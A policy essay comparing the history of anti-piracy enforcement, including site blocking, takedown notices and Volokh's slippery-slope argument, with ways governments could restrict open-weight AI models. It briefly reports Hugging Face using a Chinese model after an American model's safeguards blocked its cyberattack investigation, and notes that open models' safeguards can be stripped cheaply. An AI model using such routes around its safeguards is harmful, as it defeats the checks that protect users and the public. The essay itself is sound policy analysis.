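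In 2011 Lofgren said SOPA "would mean the end of the internet as we know it". Slashdot's *Democrat Teams Up With Movie Industry To Propose Website-Blocking Law* reports that when she introduced FADPA, she said she had worked with the technology, film and television industries for over a year on a remedy that "does not disrupt the free Internet except for the infringers". She does not say she was wrong about SOPA, and her *Lofgren, Cline, Tillis, Coons, Blackburn, and Schiff Lead Bipartisan Bill* (2026) argues that earlier bills failed because they lacked due process, threatened free speech and gave enforcers overly broad powers.

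The new bill answers several of the old objections. It leaves search engines alone, does not tell internet providers to interfere with DNS, and does not let a copyright owner cut off a site's income with a letter. According to Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren's *Rep. Lofgren Introduces Targeted Legislation to Combat Foreign Online Piracy*, FADPA also required courts to verify that a block would not interfere with lawful material before ordering it.

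The new bills also go further than SOPA in who can request a blocking order. Under SOPA, only the Attorney General could have done so, and government lawyers would have had to decide which sites were worth the effort. The 2026 bills let any copyright owner who can meet the test apply directly. As a result, courts will probably receive many more requests, from companies with a commercial interest in the outcome.

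This effort began before the Supreme Court ruled for Cox. Lofgren introduced FADPA 14 months before the ruling, and the drafts by Tillis and Issa also predate it. But the ruling gave copyright owners a better argument for blocking. Mohr told Congress in June 2026 that blocking had "taken on increased importance" for them because they could no longer rely on suing internet providers. The ruling may also have made the sponsors more determined to introduce their bills that year, although the approaching retirements are enough to explain the timing.

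### Did blocking break the internet?

Temple compares SOPA's opponents to Chicken Little, the folk-tale character who thinks the sky is falling when an acorn hits his head. She argues that many countries now block sites and their internet still works. This is a good argument against the most dramatic forecasts. British providers have blocked piracy sites since 2011, and DNS has not collapsed.

But Temple gave the lecture on which her article is based in March 2024, a month after Italy's Piracy Shield began operating. The Google Drive outage in Italy came in October 2024, and Spain's match-day blocks, which have affected hundreds of thousands of domains, began in 2025. The engineers had warned in their 2011 letter that the American bills could blacklist many "useful, law-abiding sites". That forecast now looks much more accurate than it did when Temple spoke, although most of the damage in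 Spain came from blocking shared IP addresses, not from the DNS blocking that the engineers had mainly discussed.

Opponents also still predict drastic harm to the internet. Butler (2026) writes in *Site Blocking Would Break More Than Piracy* that FADPA "could be the end of the internet as we know it", almost exactly what Lofgren had said about SOPA. An EFF campaign page calls the new proposals an "internet kill switch". That label is hard to reconcile with bills that require a court to designate each foreign site separately. The page also says site blocking does not work and never will, but visits to legal services rose after the larger British blocks.

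EFF's argument about mistakes and abuse is stronger. *Site-Blocking Will Not Defend IP, No Matter the Bill's Name* (Trendacosta, 2026) warns that the DEFEND IP Act would encourage overblocking and bad-faith attempts to block sites. People already use false takedown notices to suppress pages they dislike, and some would presumably try to misuse a blocking law. A federal lawsuit takes longer and costs more than an online form, so there should be fewer attempts, but a successful one would block a whole site instead of removing a single page.

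Temple also accuses opponents of contradicting themselves by saying both that blocking would ruin the internet and that it would be easy to avoid. Both can be true. People who want a pirated match will look for a way around a block, while customers of a small business that shares the blocked address will probably assume its website is broken. As evidence that people avoid blocks, critics use a French survey, cited by Mohr, in which about 98% of people who used an alternative DNS resolver and met a block tried another route, such as a VPN. But these people had already changed their settings, so they are probably much more determined than the average viewer.

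Another dispute is about whether the bills would lead to blocking outside the United States. Public Knowledge says that orders against global DNS resolvers cause global blocks. Both bills cover only access from the United States but, as with the European orders, a company may find it easier to block a site everywhere.

The bills' sponsors answered the technical objections of 2011 by letting each company choose its own blocking method. An internet provider could therefore block IP addresses, the method that has cut off the most lawful sites in Europe. Mohr's association wants explicit protection for shared hosting and content delivery networks. It also warns that a law that regularly blocked lawful sites would have trouble surviving a First Amendment challenge, since the amendment protects Americans' access to information as well as their speech, so an American court might strike down a system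 like Spain's.

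## Judging whether each failure led to the next measure

Between 1998 and 2026, anti-piracy enforcement grew from notices about single files to blocking orders against DNS resolvers and VPNs. One explanation is that each measure's failure created pressure for a more intrusive one. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (*Harvard Law Review*, 2003), by the American law professor Eugene Volokh, describes how this can happen. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Enforcement Need Slippery Slopes* (2022) reprints the argument.

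### Why people accept enforcement they once opposed

Volokh imagines a country where marijuana is legal. Voters can keep it legal, ban it with light enforcement, or ban it with strict enforcement, including intrusive searches and harsh penalties. Any change needs 55% of the vote. The table shows Volokh's invented vote shares.

| Order of preference | Share of voters | From legal to a light ban | From a light ban to a strict one | From legal straight to a strict ban |
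|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal, light, strict | 10% | No | No | No |
| Legal, strict, light | 20% | No | Yes | No |
| Light, legal, strict | 20% | Yes | No | No |
| Light, strict, legal | 10% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Strict, legal, light | 10% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Strict, light, legal | 30% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Total in favour** | | **60%** | **60%** | **50%** |

A strict ban on marijuana would fail if proposed at the start. But a light ban passes, and a strict one can then pass too, without anyone changing their mind. The 20% who rank the options "legal, strict, light" oppose a strict ban while marijuana is legal, but prefer it to a light ban. Volokh sums up their attitude as "Restricting marijuana is bad, but contempt for the law is even worse". The 20% who wanted only a light ban have helped bring about the result they like least, and they can't reverse it, because only 50% would vote to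 make marijuana legal again.

This works only if the swing voters think the ban is slightly unwise but that leaving it unenforced is much worse. People who think a law is extremely bad would rather see others ignore it than see it strictly enforced. Volokh's real-life example is William Howard Taft, the former president who became chief justice. Taft opposed Prohibition before it became law because he thought it would be difficult or impossible to enforce, but he later upheld harsh enforcement methods, including warrantless wiretaps.

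Volokh adds that a ban can make offenders less sympathetic, because law-abiding dealers leave the trade and criminals replace them. Something similar may have happened with piracy. In 2001 an American court could force Napster to close because the company was in the United States. The Motion Picture Association (2026), the film studios' trade association, now describes pirate sites as organised criminal enterprises that choose to operate from countries such as Russia. Tough measures against such enterprises are easier to support than tough measures against a music start-up.

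The argument fits piracy less well in another respect. Volokh's swing voters would have refused strict enforcement at the start, but copyright owners, who asked for most of the new measures, had wanted it all along. Many of the steps also came from courts rather than voters. The closest example of a swing voter is Zoe Lofgren, who opposed SOPA and now sponsors a blocking bill. But she says the new bill is better designed, so she has not clearly accepted something she once rejected.

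### Five transitions

If failures led to new measures, we should find in each case that the earlier measure had fallen short, that the people proposing the new one gave this as their reason, and that the new one applied to more people or to more general services.

| Transition | Had the earlier measure fallen short? | Did the proposers give that as their reason? | Did the new measure reach further? |
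|---|---|---|---|
| Takedown notices to warnings | Yes, against peer-to-peer sharing | Partly | Yes, from hosts to households |
| Takedown notices to SOPA | Yes, against foreign sites | Yes | Yes, to internet providers, search engines, payment firms and advertising networks |
| One blocked site to many | Yes, users moved to other sites and copies of the blocked one | Yes in France, according to Arcom | To more sites, but mainly through the same internet providers |
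| Site blocks to DNS and VPN orders | Yes, users went around the blocks | Yes, according to Arcom | Yes, to services with many lawful uses |
| Cox's victory to new blocking bills | Yes, copyright owners lost their main claim against providers | Partly | Yes, from accused subscribers to all of a provider's customers |

The answer in the second column is always yes because no measure has ended piracy, so it can't be used to distinguish a measure that failed from one that worked but left some piracy behind. The proposers' reasons are more informative, although anyone who wants stronger powers has an incentive to call the existing ones inadequate.

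The move to DNS resolvers and VPNs best fits the pattern of one measure's failure leading to the next. Arcom says sports rights holders sued these companies because people were using them to get around blocks. In a French survey of people who had encountered a block on illegal live sport in 2024, 37% said they stopped watching illegally and 15% said they turned to a legal service, so at least 48% did neither. From January to September 2025, Arcom asked internet providers to block 4,762 sports piracy domains, about twice as many as a year earlier. It also sent 80% of these requests to public DNS resolvers, which had received none in the same months of 2024, and 10% to VPN companies.

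Those companies carry out only some of the blocks, mainly arguing that they can't limit the blocks to France. Arcom now wants the power to compel intermediaries that ignore its requests, and suggests banning influencers from promoting VPNs as a way around blocks. Both proposals respond directly to trouble enforcing the previous step, which is the pattern Volokh describes. But Arcom also wants to rely on voluntary agreements with these companies where possible.

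The first transition is less clear. ICLE's *Site Blocking and Incentive-Compatible Solutions to Illicit Online Activity*, a white paper that supports blocking, says that networks such as Kazaa replaced Napster and had no central operator to receive takedown notices. The entertainment industry then began suing individual users and software developers. This supports the idea that failed notices led to action against users. France's warnings are weaker evidence, because Arcom describes them as an educational addition to court action. The June 2009 law that created them also let copyright owners ask civil courts for blocking orders, so France did not wait for warnings to fail before it allowed blocking.

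SOPA's supporters said that existing law could not deal with foreign sites, but the law had this gap from the beginning. Congress did not discover it only after notices had failed. The Motion Picture Association still makes the same argument for blocking: "Jurisdictional limits prevent us from holding the operators of these websites accountable".

When French courts began blocking sites, copies soon appeared at other addresses. Until 2022 a copyright owner had to start a new case to block each copy, which Arcom says became very burdensome. A 2021 law let Arcom extend existing court orders to these copies, and the number of domains blocked this way rose from 549 in 2023 to 838 in 2024. The law was a direct response to a failure, but it was a modest change because it mostly made the same kind of order quicker to update.

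The evidence that *Cox* led to the new American bills is mixed. PYMNTS's *Congress Eyes Unified Pirate Site-Blocking Bill After Supreme Court Copyright Decision* (2026) says the ruling created "fresh urgency" for blocking, but Lofgren and Tillis had introduced or drafted their original proposals before the ruling. Shira Perlmutter of the U.S. Copyright Office said that *Cox* left "a bit of a hole in the law" and presented blocking orders as one possible remedy, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). In its June 2026 statement to Congress, the Motion Picture Association argued for blocking without mentioning *Cox*.

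Darrell Issa's site-blocking bill was also broadened before it could be tried. Van der Sar reports in *Two U.S. Site-Blocking Bills Compete Over VPN Rules and ISP Liability* that last year's draft exempted internet providers with 1% or less of the American broadband market (fewer than about 1.2 million customers). The introduced bill dropped that exemption and added VPNs. Its drafters may have learned from Europe that people use VPNs to avoid blocks, but the United States had no blocking law in effect whose failure could have prompted the change.

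### The measures that stopped

In Volokh's example, strict enforcement can't be reversed. Anti-piracy enforcement has had several reversals, so it can't be quite that kind of slippery slope.

| Reversal | What stopped the measure | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| France gives up disconnection, 2009–2013 | A constitutional ruling, then a government decree | Warnings and fines continued |
| Congress shelves SOPA and PIPA, 2012 | Public opposition | Copyright owners sought blocking laws abroad |
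| The US alert system ends, 2017 | Probably a lack of interest in renewing it | The film studios wanted providers to deal with persistent infringers |
| Cox wins in the Supreme Court, 2026 | A court ruling | Supporters of blocking used the ruling in their case |
| The ordinary route to a French fine closes, 2026 | A court ruling | Parliament approved automatic blocking of sports streams |

Public opposition had the most lasting effect in the United States. The Capitol Forum's *Issa Says He Plans to Unveil Anti-Piracy Bill This Week* also credits technology companies and free-speech groups with helping to defeat SOPA and PIPA. Most American politicians then avoided the subject for more than a decade. But TorrentFreak's *MPA Renews Push for U.S. Site-Blocking Legislation, Citing Live Sports Piracy* (2026) reports that the defeat led copyright owners to concentrate on other countries, so the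 opposition that delayed site blocking in America may have encouraged it elsewhere.

Courts stopped particular methods without ending the effort to reduce piracy. France's Constitutional Council objected to letting an agency cut off people's internet access, but not to letting it warn them. The US Supreme Court ruled on when internet providers are liable, which left Congress free to order them to block sites. But not every measure that followed a ruling was a consequence of it. The French Senate, for example, passed the automatic blocking bill in June 2025, almost a year before the Conseil d'État ruled against parts of the warning scheme.

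Cost has more often limited enforcement than ended it. France's warning scheme survived even though each penalty cost more than the maximum fine for an individual. In December 2025 Arcom acknowledged that the scheme's cost raised legitimate questions when public money was tight. It proposed paying internet providers less to identify subscribers rather than ending the warnings.

Volokh suggests that people who support a mild rule but fear a harsh one could ask in advance for an assurance that the harsh one won't follow. The American alert agreement contained such an assurance, because it did not allow providers to disconnect anyone, but the assurance ended with the agreement. The French constitutional ruling offered better protection because copyright owners and the government could not end it by withdrawing from an agreement.

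The reversals also show that enforcement did not become steadily harsher. France gave up disconnecting households, and American providers no longer face much pressure to disconnect customers. Blocking spread instead. It is gentler on people accused of piracy because it punishes no individual user, but it affects every customer of the companies that carry it out, including people who have never pirated anything.

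### Success also led to more enforcement

In France, a measure that worked did not reduce the demand for new ones, as it should have if failure were the main cause. Arcom reports that the audience for illegal websites and apps fell from 11.7 million people in 2021 to 7.6 million in 2025, the lowest level it has measured. It attributes much of the fall to the blocking powers in the 2021 law, yet in the same report it calls for automatic blocking, stronger powers and more help from intermediaries.

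Arcom probably gives the law too much credit. The audience had already fallen from 15 million in 2018 to 11.7 million in 2021, or about 8% a year. If it had kept falling at that rate, it would have reached

11.7 × (11.7 / 15)^(4/3) ≈ 8.4 million

in 2025. The real figure was about 0.8 million lower, so the earlier trend could account for roughly four fifths of the fall after 2021. This is a rough calculation, since the pandemic affected both periods and the earlier decline might have slowed without the new law. It also leaves out most illegal IPTV.

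The Motion Picture Association likewise asks Congress to allow site blocking because it believes blocking has worked in other countries. It says blocks there have cut traffic to the targeted sites by as much as 60% to 90%. Apparent success abroad, as well as failure at home, can therefore lead to a new law.

A simpler explanation is that copyright owners ask for whatever protects their income, and sometimes get it. Marcus and colleagues argue that owners are quick to request blocks in much of Europe because other companies pay for them. They also point out that copyright lasted 14 years under the first British statute, with one possible renewal, and now lasts until 70 years after the creator's death. They blame lobbying by Hollywood studios for the longer term. Their account is one-sided, but copyright protection can indeed expand without any earlier measure having failed.

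The French figures do not fit the argument about costs well. Internet providers there generally pay to block sites that pirate films and music, while sports rights holders must agree with providers on how to divide the cost. Yet providers have blocked 10,872 sports domains at Arcom's request since 2022, far more than under the procedure for copies of film, music and book sites. Sports companies evidently care more about the pressure to act during a match than about sharing the cost.

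Lobbying alone can't explain the outcome either. Copyright owners had powerful allies in 2012 and still lost, because millions of people and several large technology companies opposed them.

### The move from file sharing to streaming

Some measures lost value because people changed how they watched films. The share of French online pirates using peer-to-peer networks fell from 73% in 2009 to 18% in 2025, partly because faster connections made streaming practical. A warning scheme that detects only peer-to-peer sharing would have become less useful even if every warning had worked.

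Under Arcom's procedure for copied sites, illegal IPTV services accounted for 6% of blocking requests in 2023, 28% in 2024 and 40% in the first nine months of 2025. Growth in IPTV's audience explains this rise better than any failure of the warnings, since Arnold and colleagues found little sign that warnings had pushed French users as a whole towards other kinds of piracy.

Enforcement can still influence technology. ICLE says Napster's closure encouraged developers to build networks without a central server, which left users as the most obvious targets for copyright owners. Shutting down one company seems to have produced a system that was harder to control. But decentralised networks also had technical advantages, and BitTorrent made large downloads much faster, so developers might have built them anyway.

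### Cheaper and better legal services

Legal supply may also explain how much people pirate. Music piracy in the EU fell by 77% between early 2017 and late 2023, from an average of 2.6 monthly visits per internet user to 0.6. Film piracy on websites also fell, but less steeply. Marcus and colleagues attribute these declines mainly to legal services becoming cheaper and offering more. Even ICLE, which supports blocking, agrees that Netflix and Spotify gave people less reason to pirate.

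The research supports a substantial effect but doesn't show that legal services did all the work. The strategies that Danaher, Smith and Telang reviewed in 2020, such as putting content on convenient digital services or shortening the wait between releases, each reduced piracy by at most 25%. At that rate, it would take about five successive improvements, each cutting the remaining piracy by a quarter, to produce the fall in music piracy:

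0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24

That is possible over seven years in which catalogues grew and services spread, but enforcement and other changes may have contributed too.

Poort and Quintais (2019) found that higher-income countries had fewer pirates per legal user. This suggests affordability matters, although richer countries may also have better legal services and stricter enforcement. A 2023 survey by the EU's intellectual property office found that 61% of people who admitted using illegal sources also used paid legal ones. Many pirates are evidently willing to pay for some content, so a better offer might persuade them to pay for more.

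It is harder to show that piracy rose again when film studios and sports leagues divided their content among more services. Marcus and colleagues argue that this division drives people to piracy. They cite the owner of a Spanish second-division football club, who complained that he needed several subscriptions to follow his own team and often could not watch its matches from abroad. His complaint illustrates why someone might pirate, but it is not evidence of how many people do.

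Illegal IPTV provides better, though still indirect, evidence. For a small fee, these services combine thousands of television channels with films and series from companies such as Netflix, Disney+ and Canal+, which a legal customer would have to buy separately. In France, 11% of internet users say they use illegal IPTV, and two thirds of them began within the past three years. Some may have wanted a single subscription, while others may have wanted a cheaper one or moved from a pirate website.

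The usual data can't settle the question. The firm that produces the EU figures counts visits to websites, but someone who watches illegal IPTV may visit a website only once, to subscribe. Sandvine, which used to measure internet traffic directly, stopped reporting pirate traffic after 2020 because encryption and new apps made it hard to identify. Total piracy could therefore rise while website piracy fell, and neither source would show it.

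Legal viewing is often split among more services for sport than for other content, and governments and courts have also gone furthest against sports piracy, with live blocking and orders to VPN providers. A better legal offer might reduce some of the pressure for such measures. Ligue 1+, which shows nearly all the matches in France's top football division, gained more than a million subscribers within a month of its launch in 2025. Arcom cites this as evidence that an affordable service helps reduce piracy, but it does not say how many of those subscribers had previously watched illegally.

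## Orders that could restrict the distribution of AI weights

A government that wanted to keep people from using an open-weight model could give orders to many of the companies that copyright owners have pursued, and to others, such as the cloud companies that run models for customers. The table lists six possible orders, from narrowest to widest.

| Order | Closest anti-piracy measure | Who has tried or proposed it? |
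|---|---|---|
| Developers must not publish the weights | Ban on distributing software that breaks copy protection | China screens models before public release, and some Americans want mandatory safety tests |
| Model hubs must remove the files | Takedown notice | Meta sent copyright notices in 2023 |
| Cloud companies must not host the model | Asking a pirate site's host to cut it off | US officials considered conditions on hosting in 2025 |
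| Businesses must not use it | None | Members of Congress propose it for government work and sensitive infrastructure |
| Internet providers must block foreign hubs | Site blocking | China has blocked Hugging Face |
| Individuals must not possess it | None | Britain proposed it in 2025 for tools designed to create child abuse images |

The first order has no direct equivalent in anti-piracy enforcement, because film studios want to publish their own work. The nearest is another part of the DMCA, which bans distributing software that unlocks protected films. Bans on use and possession have no close equivalent either, because enforcers have concentrated on people who supply or share pirated copies. France, for example, fines internet subscribers who let someone share films over their connection, but it doesn't fine them for having a pirated film on a hard drive.

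The British proposal covers only tools made for one criminal purpose, not general-purpose models. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a much broader bill in January 2025. It would have banned imports of Chinese AI technology, which critics took to include downloading a Chinese model.

### Meta's notices after the LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA language model to approved researchers under a noncommercial licence. A week later someone posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package on 4chan, an anonymous message board, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Users soon put the model on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta responded with takedown notices.

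Meta (2023) sent one of these notices to GitHub on 20 March. GitHub applied it to 403 repositories (project folders), which included the original and other users' copies of it. Meta had alleged that all or most of the copies infringed as much as the original, and GitHub accepts such a claim for networks of more than 100 repositories. One notice therefore achieved far more than it would on a cyberlocker, where the owner has to identify each copy. But the notice also covered material that helped people download the model, so 403 is not a count of copies of the weights.

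The notices could not remove the BitTorrent copies. In June two senators complained to Meta that the leak had made the model available to anyone in the world "without monitoring or oversight", according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023).

Takedown notices also depend on a copyright owner who objects to the copying. A developer that gives its weights away has no reason to send a notice, and a government that considers the model dangerous has no copyright in it. The government would need either a new law or the hub's cooperation to have the weights removed.

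### What hubs remove on their own

Hugging Face had no policy for dealing with dangerous models when it faced its first big controversy. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model trained on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's far-right politics board. He had already used it to post more than 30,000 messages there. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) reports that three days after the upload, Hugging Face's chief executive suggested keeping the model online with more warnings but without the features that let visitors run it in one click, and that the staff eventually blocked access completely.

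The first suggestion would have made the model harder for casual users to run but kept it available to researchers, for example to study how to detect hate speech. A takedown notice cannot limit access selectively in this way. Gorwa and Veale argue that models are harder to moderate than videos because a model can reproduce harmful material from its training data and is also a tool with many uses. In 2023 they found hubs making moderation decisions "without clear legal or policy guidance".

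The decisions were not always consistent. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* reports that a co-founder of Hugging Face removed a model that imitated China's president, citing rules on political use and impersonation. Similar models of the American president stayed online.

Civitai, a hub for image-generation models, removed files on a much larger scale. In May 2025 it banned models designed to depict real people, which users had often used to make nonconsensual sexual images. The site blamed pressure from payment processors and new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. SOPA would have required payment firms to cut off piracy sites, but in this case their pressure helped bring about the ban without a court order.

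By then many people had copies. Earlier that month, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted nearly 35,000 downloadable deepfake models, most of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 times per model.

Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people after banning them. A reporter used their list to look for the deleted models elsewhere and found more than 5,000 on Hugging Face (404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*). Civitai had announced the ban in advance, which gave users time to organise an archive through a chat group. They also shared software that copied models to Hugging Face in batches.

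The archivists gave the files generic names, such as "Test model", so visitors to Hugging Face could not find them by searching for a celebrity's name. A separate website matched each model's old name or address to its new location. Film piracy works the same way when a cyberlocker stores a film and a linking site helps people find it.

About a tenth of the deleted models had reappeared on this one hub. The true share could be higher, because the reporter did not search every site and many people had kept copies at home. But Civitai's ban probably reduced casual use, since people now had to know about the archive's website. Hugging Face could delete every file whose hash appears on the Zurich list, although this would miss altered copies. The company did not respond to 404 Media, and its rules did not explicitly forbid models of real people.

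### Kimi K3 and the options in Washington

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that scored close to the best American systems and cost much less to use. It promised to publish the weights on 27 July. American officials accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, a practice called distillation. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) notes that Moonshot denied this, and quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's view that Fable 5 came out too late to have had much influence.

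Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). Moonshot, a Chinese developer, published its weights on schedule a few days later. The US government could threaten Moonshot, but only the Chinese government could directly order it not to publish. Chinese law already requires developers to submit a model for content screening before they offer it to the public in China. Uren also mentions reports that the Chinese government was considering export restrictions on open-weight models, so China may restrict these models before the United States does.

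The Trump administration had considered acting against Chinese models in 2025. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four options:

- The Commerce Department could add Chinese developers to its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations.
- Commerce could also use its powers over supply chains to write rules against the models.
- The White House could let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.
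- Security agencies could publish a warning that discouraged companies from using the models.

Officials who opposed more regulation stopped all four. After Kimi K3, officials revived some of these ideas and discussed new ones, including declaring a national emergency to restrict business dealings involving Chinese models and banning the models from government systems.

The Entity List seems a poor tool for this purpose because it controls what Americans send to a company, whereas the weights go from the company to Americans. The experience with Zhipu, another Chinese developer, casts doubt on a claim by one of Axios' sources that a listing would effectively cut off American access. Zhipu is already on the list, yet the American coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have built its models into their products. In July 2026 Hugging Face used a Zhipu model to investigate a cyberattack on its own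 systems, after an American model's safeguards had blocked the work.

Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* identifies a more suitable power in the Commerce Department's programme for information and communications technology. The department could use it to bar American companies from hosting Chinese models or connecting customers to versions that run in China. The restriction could cover a single company's products, like the 2024 ban on the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, or a whole category of technology, like a 2025 rule on Chinese and Russian technology in connected vehicles. A ban on hosting would resemble an order to a pirate site's host, but it would apply to large American companies, which could hardly ignore it.

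### The industry letter and Anthropic's reply

Many companies feared that rules against Chinese models would spread to all open ones. On 24 July, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Hugging Face and 21 other organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. By 2 August it had 235 signatories, including Amazon and OpenAI (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

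The letter concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. It argues that defenders need models as capable as attackers' models, and that outside researchers can find weaknesses in open models more easily than in closed ones. The signatories also have commercial reasons to want open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and many of the other companies build products on them.

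Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, did not sign. Three days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that Anthropic was not advocating a ban on open-weight models "as a category". It wanted the government to keep powerful chips from authoritarian countries, stop large-scale distillation and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

A testing requirement could still amount to an order not to publish if the law forbade the release of models that failed. MacCarthy wants Congress to require risk assessments before release, including for open-weight models. Neither side supports a total ban, so they disagree mainly about whether a government should be able to stop individual releases. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors.

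In August the White House adopted a voluntary scheme under which companies can submit closed models for review before release. Under its text, nothing in the scheme should be read as restricting open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). One lobbyist told Axios that limits on Chinese models were "an access and procurement fight" that officials were still negotiating separately.

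### Bars on government use

Congress took up that dispute in the autumn. As of mid-October, Chinese open-weight models remained broadly legal for American businesses, and the Commerce Department had not put any developer on the Entity List for distillation (Zhou 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*). Members of Congress proposed narrower bans, which the table compares.

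| Proposal | Who could not use the models? | What would it cover? |
|---|---|---|
| China FIREWALL Act, 1 October 2026 | Federal agencies | Models from "foreign entities of concern" and software built on them |
| Senate defence bill, section 1651 | The Defense Department | Models from at least ten Chinese developers, and models derived from them |
| House chairs' report, 20 November 2026 | Federal contractors, in their government work, and operators of sensitive infrastructure | Models developed in China |

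The FIREWALL Act would require agencies to remove affected AI applications from their existing systems, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. An American company that built its product on a Chinese model could no longer sell that product to the government, even if it ran the model on its own computers, though private customers could still buy the product.

The defence bill has a better chance of becoming law because Congress passes one every year. By October the full House had passed its version and a Senate committee had approved the Senate's, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). Section 1651 of the Senate version covers "derivative" models, including those made by further training, compressing or merging a restricted model, or by training another model on its outputs. The drafters evidently expected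 people to rename or lightly alter a banned model, much as pirate sites reopen under new names. European courts responded to reopened sites by letting enforcers add new addresses to existing orders, but an altered model has no address that would reveal its origin.

The Republican chairs of two House committees issued the report of 20 November. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party had spent seven months investigating why companies such as Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's developer used Chinese models. They found that the models were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the leading American ones. They warned that anyone could remove an open model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

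The chairs compare the models to telecoms equipment from Huawei. A House committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The comparison supports acting early, but the chairs acknowledge that a model is much harder to trace than physical equipment, because someone can download it once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

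They therefore recommend a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", which lists the AI components in a product, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). A bar on contractors would depend heavily on such records. The government could require them in its contracts and penalise contractors who lied. Film studios never had such power over viewers, so the bar should be easier to enforce than most anti-piracy measures, and it would affect far fewer people.

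The chairs' 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative, and in September a bill to promote American open models advanced in Congress, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). These proposals are the equivalent of improving the legal supply in anti-piracy policy. Many companies chose Chinese models for their price and quality, so a good American alternative could win some of them over without a ban. It would not reassure anyone worried about what a capable open model can do, wherever it comes from.

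### Export rules and published weights

Export rules mainly govern what leaves the United States, so they suit American models better than Chinese ones. Even for American models, the rules have a large exception, because the main American export regulations do not cover "published" information that is generally available to the public, according to the legal website Lawfare.

The Biden administration kept this approach in a January 2025 rule on AI. The rule controlled exports of certain closed weights but excluded weights that a developer had released publicly. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises this exclusion as self-defeating. A company could need a licence to send a model to one foreign customer but not to publish its weights for everyone. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule. To stop American developers from publishing weights, the government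 would probably have to narrow the exception or get a new law from Congress.

The strongest use of export rules so far applied to models with unpublished weights. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic switched both models off for all customers because it could not check every user's nationality. Cisco had responded to a French blocking order in much the same way. The Next Web calls the June order the first export control on specific AI models rather than chips.

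The order's legal basis is uncertain. Anthropic's customers send questions to a model that stays on the company's servers, and it is unsettled whether answering a foreigner's question "exports" anything, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. Sending someone the weights looks much more like an ordinary export, but the exception applies once the developer has published them. The government's legal position may therefore be weakest for hosted models and published weights, although only the hosted models can be switched off.

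Khawam argues that export controls can still work if they apply at the right points. One such point is the computing power developers need to train a model. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips over the internet, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The rule could delay future models, but it does not restrict the distribution of existing ones.

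### Are weights speech?

The First Amendment could prevent the US government from restricting the publication of weights at all. If weights are speech, a law requiring a licence to publish them would be a prior restraint, a restriction imposed before publication, which American courts rarely allow.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights differ from source code because programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, while weights mainly give instructions to a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Another article on Lawfare disagrees, arguing that language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech" because they are models of human expression. If so, the government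 would have to show that a restriction was narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. The article still accepts that lawmakers can regulate AI systems if they are careful about what they regulate.

Rozenshtein has the better argument about whether the weights file itself is speech, because nobody can read an opinion in a list of numbers. But a court would probably also consider why the government wanted to restrict the file. In the anti-piracy case *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that computer code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. A government could use the same reasoning to restrict the weights of a model that helps people carry out cyberattacks.

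A government would have more trouble restricting a model because of its opinions. Part of the case against Chinese models rests on such objections. Just Security, for example, complains that they deny the Tiananmen Square massacre and repeat Beijing's territorial claims. A restriction based on these answers would look much more like censorship than one based on tests of hacking ability, even if both applied to the same weights.

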